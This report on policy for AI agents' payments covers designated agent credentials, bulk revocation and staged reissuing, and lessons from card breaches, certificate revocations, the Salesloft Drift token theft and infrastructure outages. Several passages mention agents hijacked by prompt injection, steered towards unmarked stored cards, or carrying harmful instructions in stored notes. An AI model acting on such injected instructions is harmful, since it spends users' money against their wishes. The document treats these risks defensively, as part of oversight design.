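Merchants can already make a cheaper check before they ship. Mastercard and Visa both support a zero-amount request to check whether an account is valid, and it should fail if the token is suspended. PayPal lists Visa's price for a domestic check in Europe at €0.0059 from April 2026, so checking a million orders would cost €5,900. To encourage these checks, the networks could protect merchants from losses caused by the agent if they check in the hour before shipping.

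An agent token should be able to start a subscription only if the user has approved one in the mandate, with a maximum amount and an end date. The network should refuse later charges that lack the identifier linking them to the first payment. It should also prevent merchants from replacing the agent's token with a card number or a token of their own, because suspending the agent's token would not stop charges made with the replacement.

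## Whether agents should have to use designated payment credentials

Most of the protections described so far work only if an agent pays with its own token rather than the user's ordinary card number. A regulator or card network could require agents to pay only with credentials that mark a payment as an agent's, encourage the use of such credentials through fees and liability rules, or let agents use ordinary cards, accounts and wallets.

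### What consumer agents pay with now

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can buy things through any account the user connects. In November 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which replaces the user's card details with a payment token. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The wallet launched only for US subscribers to the Pro plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots became available on a cheaper plan on December 2. Some users may therefore have an agent that can shop but no wallet designed for it.

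Meta's agent, Muse, can pay with a one-time card from Link, a digital wallet run by Stripe. Link can restrict the card to an amount, a currency and a merchant, and the user approves each request (Hill, *Giving agents the ability to pay*). But Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also announces support for the password manager 1Password, so that Muse can use the user's existing logins. If Muse logs in to a shop that has stored the user's card, the payment may look like any other purchase by that user.

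| How the agent pays | What someone can stop |
|---|---|
| Payment token in ChatGPT Wallet | The token, while the user's card keeps working |
| One-time card from Link | The agent's connection to Link, and any card it has not yet used |
| Mastercard's virtual card for agents, launched in September 2026 | The virtual card |
| Card stored in the user's account at a shop | The shop account or the user's card |
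| Card number typed in by the agent | The user's card |

### What a requirement would gain

If an agent uses a designated credential, a bank that would hesitate to block the customer's card on a 5% suspicion might well suspend the agent's token instead.

Marked payments can also be counted. Without a count, a regulator who hears of 10,000 disputed agent purchases can't tell whether they came from 1 million purchases or 1 billion.

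A bulk revocation order also stops only the spending that uses marked credentials. In the earlier example, the platform's 10 million agents make $500,000 of purchases a minute. If 80% of that spending uses marked credentials, one revocation order to the card networks stops $400,000 a minute. The other $100,000 a minute, or $6 million an hour, continues until the platform stops the agents or banks start blocking customers' cards.

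None of these gains requires the merchant to see the mark. The card issuer and the network could recognise an agent's token while the merchant sees an ordinary card payment. Merchants who want to know whether they are dealing with an agent would need a separate signal, and it is harder to decide whether they are entitled to one.

### Agents that do not comply

A criminal who builds an agent to spend stolen card numbers will not register it, so requiring designated payment credentials does little to stop that agent. Banks would have to rely on the fraud checks they already use.

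Many emergencies, however, start with a faulty model update or a prompt injection on a platform that was trying to follow the rules. Its agents would already hold marked credentials when the problem appeared. The requirement is therefore useful against accidents and hijacked agents, but weak against platforms that set out to do harm. An attacker who hijacks an agent might also steer it towards a stored card that isn't marked, so the platform should prevent its agents from using unmarked cards at all.

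The requirement is also hard to enforce against agents that operate a browser as a person would, because a bank can't decline unmarked agent payments if it can't tell them from the user's own. The company that runs the agent can tell them apart, so the duty should fall on that company. This leaves out agents that people run on their own computers with open-weight models, unless the agent's wallet applies the rule.

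### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on whether agents must identify themselves concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in assistant can shop on Amazon in the user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold during the appeal.

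On August 4 the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision depended largely on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

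The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. The new complaint relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. No final judgment had been reported by early December.

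The ruling does not give agents a general right to shop unannounced. Amazon can still set terms for its site, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the court decided on the facts presented. Those facts differ for Muse, which runs in a browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, so a court could find that Meta accesses the shop as well as the user.

Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon complained that the agent does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. The block suggests that a large retailer can recognise at least some agents that do not identify themselves, perhaps more easily when they run in a company's cloud than on a customer's laptop.

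Platforms would have a strong reason to evade the rule if merchants could see the mark on an agent's payment credential, because merchants could use it to refuse every agent, including those that compete with their own services. Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping agent and plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

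One remedy is to give agents something in return for identifying themselves. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that a website may not refuse an agent merely because it is automated, provided the agent meets conditions that include revocable authorisation from the user, auditable records and limits on the rate of requests. In the paper's economic model, this regime does better than giving either the website or the user full control. The simulations are illustrative, so they support the reasoning but don't show how large the benefit would be.

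### Market power, privacy and choice

If agents could pay only with tokens from Visa or Mastercard, the two companies would gain control over a new kind of commerce. In Sataua (2026), *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, Phil Bruno of the payments company ACI Worldwide calls the competition to set the rules for agent payments a "land grab for infrastructure standards". PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) identifies the role of token service provider as the strategic prize.

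A rule can reduce this risk by specifying what the credential must do without specifying who supplies it. Any credential could qualify if its issuer can recognise it as an agent's, suspend it separately from the user's other means of payment, and act on an order that names the platform. A bank account with a separate number for the agent could meet these conditions. The cost of proving compliance would still favour large companies, so small platforms may need a shared service.

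Merchants will also have a reason to prefer unmarked payments if marked ones cost them more. Fortune (2026) reports that few merchants adopted Instant Checkout, OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, because of its fee. OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026.

Customers lose less privacy if only the bank and the network see the mark, because they already see the purchase. They would learn which agent platform a customer uses and for what. That could still be sensitive, for example if a person uses an agent because of a disability. A rule should therefore prohibit banks from using the mark for marketing or credit decisions.

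Users would also lose some choice, because their agents couldn't use cards or merchants that don't support agent tokens. Few people seem to want fully independent shopping agents yet, so a requirement introduced now would disrupt fewer habits than one introduced after hundreds of millions of people have connected their ordinary cards. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers commissioned by ACI Worldwide, 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. PYMNTS reports that 45% of consumers in another survey were comfortable with agents completing purchases, but that question did not rule out final approval by the user.

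### What earlier payment rules achieved

The US move to chip cards is a test of whether liability can substitute for a requirement. Before October 2015, the card issuer usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. The card networks then shifted that loss to whichever side had not adopted chips, although no law required shops to buy new terminals. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop's terminal could read only the magnetic stripe, the shop's side paid.

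Adoption took several years. Visa reported that by 2019 about 80% of US storefronts accepted chip cards, and counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded was 87% lower than in September 2015. The 87% figure excludes merchants that had not upgraded, where counterfeiters could still use the stripe. Petrol stations had a later deadline because new pumps were expensive, and the networks postponed it from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021.

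Some of the fraud probably moved online, where a chip offers no protection. The Federal Reserve's 2018 study of payments fraud found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip rule did not cause all of the remote increase, but in-person and remote fraud together still rose by $0.40 billion in the rule's first full year.

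European law requires strong customer authentication, which means a payer must usually prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. The rule took effect in September 2019, but regulators allowed extra time for online card payments, until the end of 2020 in most of the EU. The rule exempts some small and low-risk payments, and it largely doesn't cover charges that a merchant initiates.

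The European Central Bank found that fraud fell to 0.028% of the value of card payments in 2021, the lowest share since its records began. In a joint 2024 report, the central bank and the European Banking Authority found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication rule may not apply. Cross-border payments tend to be riskier anyway, so authentication accounts for only part of that gap. The Banking Authority also warned that criminals were adapting by tricking customers into approving payments themselves.

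This history supports a liability shift with a firm date for agents, but it also suggests that misuse will move to whatever the rule doesn't cover. The comparison is limited because a shop terminal can tell whether a card has a chip, whereas a bank often can't tell whether an unmarked online payment came from an agent. A liability rule for agents would therefore depend on evidence gathered after the payment.

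### Stablecoins and payments between machines

The most likely way round a rule for cards is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Blockchains, shared public ledgers, record who holds it. An agent needs only a private key to spend it, and no bank has to open an account. With x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, a purchase typically works as follows:

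1. The agent asks a service for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The service replies with the web's standard code 402, "payment required", and states the price, the accepted token and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. The service, or a company called a facilitator that handles payments for it, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
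5. The service sends the forecast.

This suits payments of a fraction of a cent, for which card fees would be too high. It matters less for shoes and hotel rooms, because most sellers still expect a card. The greater danger in an emergency is that a hijacked agent sends its whole balance to an attacker, since no chargeback can recover the money.

Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can freeze the tokens held at a particular address, which stops an agent from spending them. A freeze does not reverse completed payments or affect other cryptocurrencies, including any that the agent bought with the stablecoin beforehand. The issuer also doesn't know which addresses an agent uses, so somebody has to tell it which ones to freeze, and the agent can create a new address instantly.

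Freezing can also be slow. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in 2025 that Tether's procedure on two major blockchains involved a public request followed by a separate approval. Holders who noticed the request had moved about $78 million before the approvals took effect. Freezing a whole platform also takes longer if its agents use many addresses. If the blockchain could process 100 freeze orders a second, freezing 10 million addresses one by one would take almost 28 hours. If the platform instead kept its agents' money at one address, a single order could freeze it all, including the money of users whose agents were working normally.

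The wallet is a better place to stop these payments than the blockchain. A wallet service that holds the signing key can refuse to sign for a suspended agent, just as a card network refuses a suspended token. A facilitator can also check the agent's status before it submits a payment, but a service doesn't have to use one. Hill says Link will soon support stablecoins, which could make stablecoin payments subject to the same approvals as card payments. An agent that holds its own key escapes all these checks, so platforms should not let such a key control more money than they can afford to lose.

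Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026) describes Agent Pay for Machines, the company's service for agents that pay each other. A rule on agent credentials should cover such services as well as stablecoins. Otherwise a platform could avoid the rule by changing how its agents pay.

### Designs between a requirement and free choice

A liability shift for agents could make the platform bear the loss if its agent caused a disputed payment with an unmarked credential. Responsibility is currently unsettled. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions, the company pointed to its record of what the user had authorised but did not say who would pay.

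Let V be the value of a purchase, r the share of purchases that end in a disputed loss, and q the chance that someone can show an agent made the purchase. If a marked credential costs c more per purchase, the platform saves money by using it when:

qrV > c

Suppose V is $50, r is 0.5% and c is 10 cents. If agents' purchases can always be identified afterwards, an unmarked purchase costs the platform 25 cents in expected liability. This is more than c, so the platform switches. If only 30% can be identified, the expected cost is 7.5 cents and it doesn't switch. Charging the platform twice the loss would raise this to 15 cents, which is enough to make it switch. Requiring the platform to record every purchase and disclose the record in a dispute would raise q. Meta already shows Muse's users a full record of what the agent has done, so this requirement looks practical.

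Lower limits for unmarked payments are useful but cannot replace a stop order. If 2 million of the platform's 10 million agents use unmarked credentials, each with a limit of $100 a day, a fault could still cost $200 million in a day. The platform or wallet would have to enforce the limit, because the bank may not recognise the payments.

The best starting point is to require large platforms to use credentials that can be suspended separately wherever the merchant can accept them, and to combine this duty with liability for losses on payments that remain unmarked. Users could still choose their bank and card, and people who run their own agents would be exempt. Regulators should set the date early and extend it only for payments that cannot yet carry the mark, because each extension leaves a known gap, as it did at petrol pumps. They should tighten the duty to a full requirement only if counts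 of marked payments and disputes show that platforms are evading it. Merchants' right to know that a customer is using an agent should be settled separately, together with limits on refusing agents that can be identified and stopped.

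## Replacing credentials after a bulk revocation

An issuer can cancel millions of credentials within minutes, but the people who relied on them must wait for replacements before they can continue. Banks, certificate authorities and software companies have taken days to months to replace credentials in bulk.

### Payment cards after the Target and Home Depot breaches

Thieves stole 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target between late November and mid-December 2013. Target disclosed the theft on December 19, in the middle of the Christmas shopping season, and many banks were reluctant to block the cards. "People still need their cards," the analyst Brian Riley said in American Banker's *Should Banks Issue New Cards in Wake of Target's Data Breach?*

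After the Target breach, the largest banks had replaced about 15 million cards by January 29, according to MPR News' *15M cards replaced over Target breach* (2014). By February 18, two months after the disclosure, banks and credit unions in two trade groups had replaced 21.8 million cards, or 54.5% of the stolen numbers (CU Times, 2014). That count omits banks outside the two groups. Some banks also chose to watch for fraud instead of replacing cards, so the figure doesn't show how fast banks could have replaced them.

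The 21.8 million replacements cost $202.6 million, or about $9.30 each. Banking Exchange's *Target payments breach costs to banks "deeply troubling"* describes a survey of 535 banks, in which the largest spent less than $3 a card. Banks with assets below $1 billion spent a little over $11 on each debit card and $12.75 on each credit card. Much of the work was answering questions. One small bank's call centre was swamped for several weeks, and another bank said each call cost as much as a card.

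In 2014 thieves took about 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. The breach cost credit unions about $8 for each of 7.2 million affected cards, including fraud and staff time, according to a survey by the Credit Union National Association.

Two days after Target disclosed its breach, JPMorgan Chase limited about 2 million debit cards to $100 in cash and $300 in purchases a day until it could replace them, rather than cancelling them immediately, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chase debit cards get limits after Target breach*. It opened a third of its branches on a Sunday for customers who needed more cash. Within days it apologised and raised the limits for most of these customers to $250 in cash and $1,000 in purchases. Press Herald noted that no other large US bank had announced limits. The higher limits roughly tripled what a thief could take from one card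 in a day, from $400 to $1,250. An agent platform could decide on limits like these before an emergency, so that it doesn't have to guess at acceptable figures during one.

### Whether replacing exposed credentials pays

Most stolen card numbers are never used, so a bank may save money by waiting for signs of fraud. Graves, Acquisti and Christin (2014), in *Should Payment Card Issuers Reissue Cards in Response to a Data Breach?*, compared the costs to society as a whole. If c is the cost of replacing a card, ρ the chance that someone uses the old one for fraud and f the resulting loss, replacement pays when:

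ρf > c

They put c at $10 and f at about $1,500, including the victim's time. To estimate ρ, they multiplied the number of US households that suffered card fraud each year by the share of fraud that came from data breaches (about 11%), then divided by the number of exposed cards that banks had not replaced. Adjusting for the number of cards per household gave 0.56%. They assumed that closer monitoring would prevent a tenth of the fraud, which put the cost of waiting at $7.50 a card, $2.50 less than replacement.

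Because the inputs were uncertain, the team also ran a simulation that drew each one at random from a plausible range. Waiting was the more expensive choice in 26% of cases. When they increased the assumed average share of fraud that came from breaches to 20%, that figure rose to 39.5%.

The adjustment for household size looks mistaken, because dividing frauds by exposed cards already gives the chance of fraud per card, about 4.2%. Without the adjustment, waiting would cost about $57 a card, clearly more than replacement. The published version, *Should Credit Card Issuers Reissue Cards in Response to a Data Breach?* (Graves, Acquisti and Christin, 2018), reversed the earlier finding and concluded that automatic replacement "may have lower social costs", again with a wide range of results.

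The same formula justifies replacing an agent's credential at a much lower risk of misuse. If the only cost is two minutes of a user's time, valued at the $15 an hour that Graves and colleagues assumed, c is 50 cents. With a $1,500 loss, replacement is worthwhile once the chance of misuse exceeds 0.033%, compared with 0.67% for a card that costs $10 to replace. If a spending limit caps the loss at $100, the agent's threshold rises to 0.5%, and waiting becomes easier to justify.

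### Website certificates after Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use to encrypt connections. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including the private key behind the site's certificate. After the flaw was disclosed on April 7, 2014, each affected site had to install the corrected software, create a new key, get a new certificate and have the old one revoked.

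*RITM* (2016) examined 254 published revocation lists and found that revocations peaked on April 16 and 17, more than a week after the disclosure. Liang Zhang's team studied popular websites and found that three weeks after the disclosure, their owners had replaced only about 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked about 13%. Many sites therefore had a new certificate while a thief could still use the old one.

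Replacing a certificate doesn't help if the site keeps the same private key, because anyone who has stolen that key can use it with the new certificate too. A separate study led by Zakir Durumeric found that 14% of the vulnerable sites that changed their certificates kept the same key.

### DigiCert's five-day revocation

In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had not properly checked who controlled some web addresses, because its system had left out an underscore. The fault affected 83,267 certificates held by 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*. Industry rules required DigiCert to revoke them within 24 hours.

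DigiCert took about 20 hours to list the certificates and notify customers, partly because the team with access to the data was not readily available. It started the 24-hour clock only when it had the list. The next day Alegeus, a healthcare financial technology company, obtained a temporary restraining order prohibiting revocation. Less than an hour later, DigiCert extended the deadline for every customer to August 3, five days after notifying them. It had also been talking to browser makers and customers about critical infrastructure operators that could not replace their certificates in time (DigiCert, 2024).

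DigiCert had planned to give more time only to exceptional cases. But it had been rejecting every request for a delay, so it had no record of which customers had a good reason. Once it allowed exceptions, customers reported so many that staff could not review them before the new deadline.

Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, reports that some customers were slow to replace their certificates because they never saw the notice or took the email for phishing. Most customers had not automated replacement, and even some that had could not finish within 24 hours. DigiCert's main remedy was to support a standard that lets a certificate authority signal a customer's software to renew early.

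One participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline but cut off critical services over a procedural error, with no sign that anyone had stolen a key. An agent platform can avoid this choice by suspending first, because it can quickly lift a suspension if a hospital or a court objects.

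Let's Encrypt faced a similar problem in 2020, when it listed 3 million certificates for revocation. It decided not to revoke many that websites were still using, since they would expire within 90 days anyway. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) found that Let's Encrypt never revoked 297,000 of the listed certificates.

### Salesloft's Drift tokens

The closest precedent for agents is a 2025 theft from Salesloft, which owns Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Intruders stole the access and refresh tokens that connected Drift to these companies' other software, such as the customer database Salesforce.

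| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 8 to 18 | The intruders used the tokens to copy customers' data from Salesforce |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesloft asked customers to reconnect |
| August 28 | Google warned that every token connected to Drift might be compromised, and Salesforce disconnected all Salesloft products |
| September 5 | Salesloft took Drift offline |
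| September 7 | Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's other products |
| September 16 | Drift came back online, and Salesloft began restoring its remaining connections in stages |

The first revocation was too narrow because the intruders had also taken tokens for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. Salesloft had initially told customers who didn't use Salesforce that the incident did not affect them. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the intruders had used some of these other tokens to read email on August 9. The breach affected more than 700 organisations, according to BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations through Salesloft Drift* (2025).

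Salesloft also asked customers to reconnect too soon. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security company Mandiant later concluded that the intrusion ended on September 5. Customers who followed Salesloft's August 20 instructions therefore gave new tokens to a system that intruders may have been able to enter for another 16 days. Salesloft said at the time that it saw no sign of continuing malicious activity, and no published evidence shows that anyone stole the new tokens.

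Salesforce's order of August 28 was so broad that it cut off Salesloft's main sales product, where Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance. Salespeople could still send emails and make calls, but their records didn't sync between Salesloft and Salesforce for ten days. After Salesforce restored the connection, Salesloft still had to help each customer reconcile the two sets of records before syncing could resume.

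Salesloft could cancel the tokens it managed, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each outside service.

### What is different for agents

An agent's software can request a new credential in seconds, with nothing to print or post. The software must check regularly whether the issuer wants it to renew early, or it won't request a replacement until the old credential fails. The issuer should not ask for early renewal until engineers have fixed the fault.

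Replacing some credentials also requires the user, who may have to log in again, re-enrol a card or sign a new mandate. These steps take a minute or two, but the user first has to notice the request and trust it.

Criminals will exploit the confusion by sending fake messages asking people to reconnect their agents. The platform should put the real request inside the app where the user normally manages the agent. Any email should tell the user to open the app and should not include a link.

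The platform can send users fewer approval requests by storing proof of their consent separately from the credential. If someone steals an access token but could not have altered the consent record, the issuer can grant a new token under the existing consent. If the attacker could have created or widened consents, every affected user has to approve again.

A new credential does not fix a fault in the agent itself. An agent that still has harmful instructions in its stored notes, or still uses a compromised tool, may misbehave again as soon as it regains access.

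### Restoring service in stages

1. **Suspend.** The platform suspends every credential the order covers and stops renewals. It also lists the keys that customers manage themselves and tells those customers which ones to disable. It revokes any credential that someone may have copied.
2. **Sort by need.** Each agent's record should already state what happens if the agent stops for an hour, a day or a week. An agent that reorders hospital supplies comes before one that looks for cheap concert tickets. To discourage exaggeration, the platform can limit the share of each customer's agents in the highest class. Until the fix is ready, a person should take over the most urgent work, or the agent can have read-only access.
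3. **Fix.** Engineers remove the cause, replace any exposed private keys, and clear harmful instructions from stored notes and queued jobs. Where intruders have been inside the platform, an outside investigator should confirm that they are gone. Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's other products only after Mandiant had validated the repairs, according to Martin, in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*.
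4. **Re-verify.** Test agents repeat the original attack with new credentials, and verifiers must still refuse the old ones. The platform also compares its records with those of outside services, so that an agent doesn't order goods that its user has since bought in person.
5. **Reissue in batches.** The first agents to return get low spending limits and narrow permissions. If any of them misbehaves, the platform suspends the batch and goes back to step 3. It raises the limits after a set period without trouble.

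The first batch of replacement credentials should go to a random sample of agents, as a test, and the second to the most urgent cases. A first batch made up only of urgent cases might not reveal a fault that affects other agents, because hospital agents, for example, may use different tools from shopping agents.

With 10,000 agents and a limit of $20 a day each, the first batch can lose at most $200,000 in a day. If no agent shows the fault, the platform can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 0.03% of the agents the sample represents, or about 30 in a second batch of 100,000. This holds only if the fault would appear during monitoring. An attacker who still has access can wait until the limits rise, just as card thieves can hold stolen numbers until banks monitor them less closely.

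### How long 10 million agents would take

Suppose all 10 million agents on the platform need new credentials, and 20% of them also need fresh approval from their users. With hour-long tokens, the issuer normally renews 2,800 credentials a second. At that rate, it could replace the other 8 million in about 48 minutes.

The 2 million approvals depend on people. If half of the users who haven't yet approved do so each day, the time until only R agents are still waiting is:

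t = h × log₂(U / R)

Here U is the number of agents that need approval at the start, and h is the time it takes half of the remaining users to respond. If U is 2 million and h is one day, the number of agents still waiting falls to 100,000 after 4.3 days, and 99% of the platform's agents can work again. If h is a week, reaching that point takes 30 days.

The next table adds the batches. The platform requests approvals as soon as the fix passes its tests. It draws the first three batches from the agents that need no approval and releases the remaining agents after 24 hours.

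| Time after the fix passes its tests | Agents working again | Share of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 hours | 110,000 | 1.1% |
| 12 hours | 1.11 million | 11% |
| 25 hours | 9 million | 90% |
| 2 days | 9.5 million | 95% |
| 4.3 days | 9.9 million | 99% |
| 7.6 days | 9.99 million | 99.9% |

The response rate is an assumption, and the last two rows are probably optimistic. If 5% of the 2 million users never respond, the platform will not get past 99%. It should delete the credentials of those users' agents after a few months, since keeping credentials for agents that nobody misses adds risk and has no benefit.

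If the platform released each agent as soon as that agent had a credential, the agents that need approval would account for about 96% of the lost working time. Halving their number would then reduce the lost time far more than doubling the issuer's speed.

The pauses between batches add about 8 million agent-days of lost work (an agent-day is one agent stopped for one day). In the earlier example, a needless stop cost 20 cents an agent and a real fault did $50 million of harm. If the 20 cents covers a full day, the pauses cost about $1.6 million. They are worth it if there is more than about a 3% chance that the fault comes back and the early batches would reveal it in time. The platform could shorten the pauses to an hour or two after a simple mistake that engineers fully understand, but it should keep them at full length after an intrusion like the one at Drift.

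The platform also needs staff to answer users' questions. If 2% of the 2 million users call and each call takes six minutes, the calls add up to 4,000 hours, or a full working week for 100 staff. Sending 100,000 approval requests an hour would spread them over 20 hours and shorten the queues.

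## Protecting the revocation system against failure, theft and misuse

A system that can stop 10 million agents within minutes can also do great damage. A failure may stop every agent or leave nobody able to stop any of them. A thief may steal the system's keys, or the people who lawfully control it may abuse it. Payment networks and cloud companies have already had each of these problems.

### When a central check fails and everything stops

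On June 1, 2018, a switch in Visa's main European data centre partly failed. According to Finextra's *Visa says 5.2m payments failed during 10 hour outage*, people attempted 51.2 million payments between 14:35 and 00:45 the next day, and about 10% failed. American Banker's *Visa blames European outage on systems it had been phasing out* reports that the failure rate reached 35% during two peaks of 10 and 50 minutes. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator gives a shorter duration for the outage, about six hours.

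Visa had a second data centre ready to take over, but because the switch had failed only partly, the main site kept trying to synchronise messages with the backup. Banking Day's *Foreign News* explains that this created a backlog, which slowed the backup too. According to Tech Monitor, Visa admitted that it had no software to detect such a failure automatically. Visa later replaced parts of the switch and planned software to shut down a malfunctioning system so that the other data centres could ignore it. The Bank of England (2019) took supervisory action, and Visa accepted every recommendation of an independent review.

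A revocation service with a backup could fail in the same way. Its operator should be able to disconnect a faulty server completely, and should test the backup both by switching off the main server and by damaging its connections.

### An outage that disabled an emergency control

Google checks each request to its cloud services against policies, such as limits on how much a customer may use. On May 29, 2025, its engineers added a feature to the program that makes these checks. They released it region by region, but the new code contained a fault that only a certain kind of policy change would trigger. On June 12 such a change, with some fields left blank by mistake, entered the system. Google's databases copied it worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, gives these approximate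 times:

| Time after the crashes began | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause |
| 25 minutes | An off switch for the faulty part of the check was ready |
| 40 minutes | The off switch had reached every region |
| 1 hour | Google posted its first public report |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | The slowest region recovered |

Google had already built the off switch, but needed about half an hour to apply it after finding the cause. The public report was late because the status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed. One region recovered more slowly than the others because its programs all queried one database at once as they restarted.

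Agents could overload an issuer in the same way after an outage. If all 10 million requested new tokens within a minute, the issuer would receive about 167,000 requests a second, 60 times the normal rate for hour-long tokens. If each agent instead waited a random time of up to an hour, the rate would stay at about 2,800 requests a second.

*Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes a related failure at Cloudflare, which began about seven minutes after Google's and lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes. A data store that many Cloudflare services use had lost its outside cloud provider. According to Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), the company had moved to a single provider earlier that year, knowing that this was riskier. It had meant the arrangement to be temporary.

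The failed controls included the emergency override for disconnecting WARP, the program that connects customers' devices to Cloudflare's network. The override relied on the same data store as the services it was meant to control. An agent platform should therefore run its revocation service on separate storage and networks, with its own login system and status page.

### Stolen keys

In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China, signed its own access tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. It used them to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

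Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced keys of this type by hand, and after that process led to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether, which left the 2016 key valid for two more years. Microsoft had no automatic warning about old keys.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it work for business email too. A verifier must check both that the signature is valid and that the key is allowed to sign that kind of credential. Revocation drills should therefore include a test credential signed with a genuine key of the wrong type.

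Microsoft had to withdraw the key itself, because the group could use it to replace any forged tokens that were cancelled. Microsoft did so on June 24, eight days after the State Department reported the intrusion. It also had to clear stored data from other systems that might still have accepted the forged tokens. When the review ended nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

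Someone who stole an agent platform's issuing key could create credentials that no principal had authorised. Stealing the revocation key could let them stop every agent or, if the same key lifts suspensions, restart agents that investigators had stopped.

The platform needs to be able to replace both keys without an outage. It can send verifiers the next key in advance, have them accept both the old and new keys for a few days, and then withdraw the old one. If it does this every month, it will discover most faults in the process while the old key still works. After a theft, it has to skip the overlap and, if the stolen key is the issuing key, replace every token signed with it.

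### A lawful holder who abuses the switch

In December 2010, Visa Europe and Mastercard blocked donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing confidential US diplomatic cables. According to Finextra, WikiLeaks claimed that blocks by these and other payment companies cut off 95% of its donations and cost it more than $20 million.

DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, arranged another way to receive them through Valitor, the local partner of Visa and Mastercard. Valitor shut this off without notice on July 8, 2011, just as donations began to arrive (Daðason, 2015, *Wikileaks collectors' request denied*). DataCell complained to the European Commission, which found no breach of competition rules (Computerworld, *WikiLeaks donations by Visa ruled OK in Iceland*).

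In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court called Valitor's refusal to process WikiLeaks payments "baseless" and gave it 15 days to comply before facing fines of 800,000 kronur ($6,800) a day (American Banker, *Iceland’s Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*). Card donations became possible again in May, about 29 months after the original block (American Banker, *WikiLeaks Sees Credit Card Donations Return After Court Ruling*). A district court did not order Valitor to pay damages until 2019, when it set them at 1.2 billion kronur, or roughly $10 million (Arion Bank, *Based on the conclusion of the District Court* (2019)).

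The Supreme Court enforced Valitor's contract with DataCell, so its ruling does not give everyone a right to card payments. The case still shows how long a block can last when nothing requires the companies to review it. A network that could refuse all payments from one agent platform would have similar power over the platform and its customers.

### When to fail open and when to fail closed

During Cloudflare's June 2025 outage, its login service failed closed, refusing every login that depended on a user's identity. Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, could have blocked visitors from customers' websites, so engineers used a kill switch to let them through. While the switch was on, the same Turnstile token could work more than once, which gave attackers a possible way past the test.

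Google decided after its outage that its policy checks should fail open. This is sensible for usage limits, because a customer who exceeds one for an hour does little harm. But failing open would be dangerous for payments, because a thief could disable the check and then spend the money.

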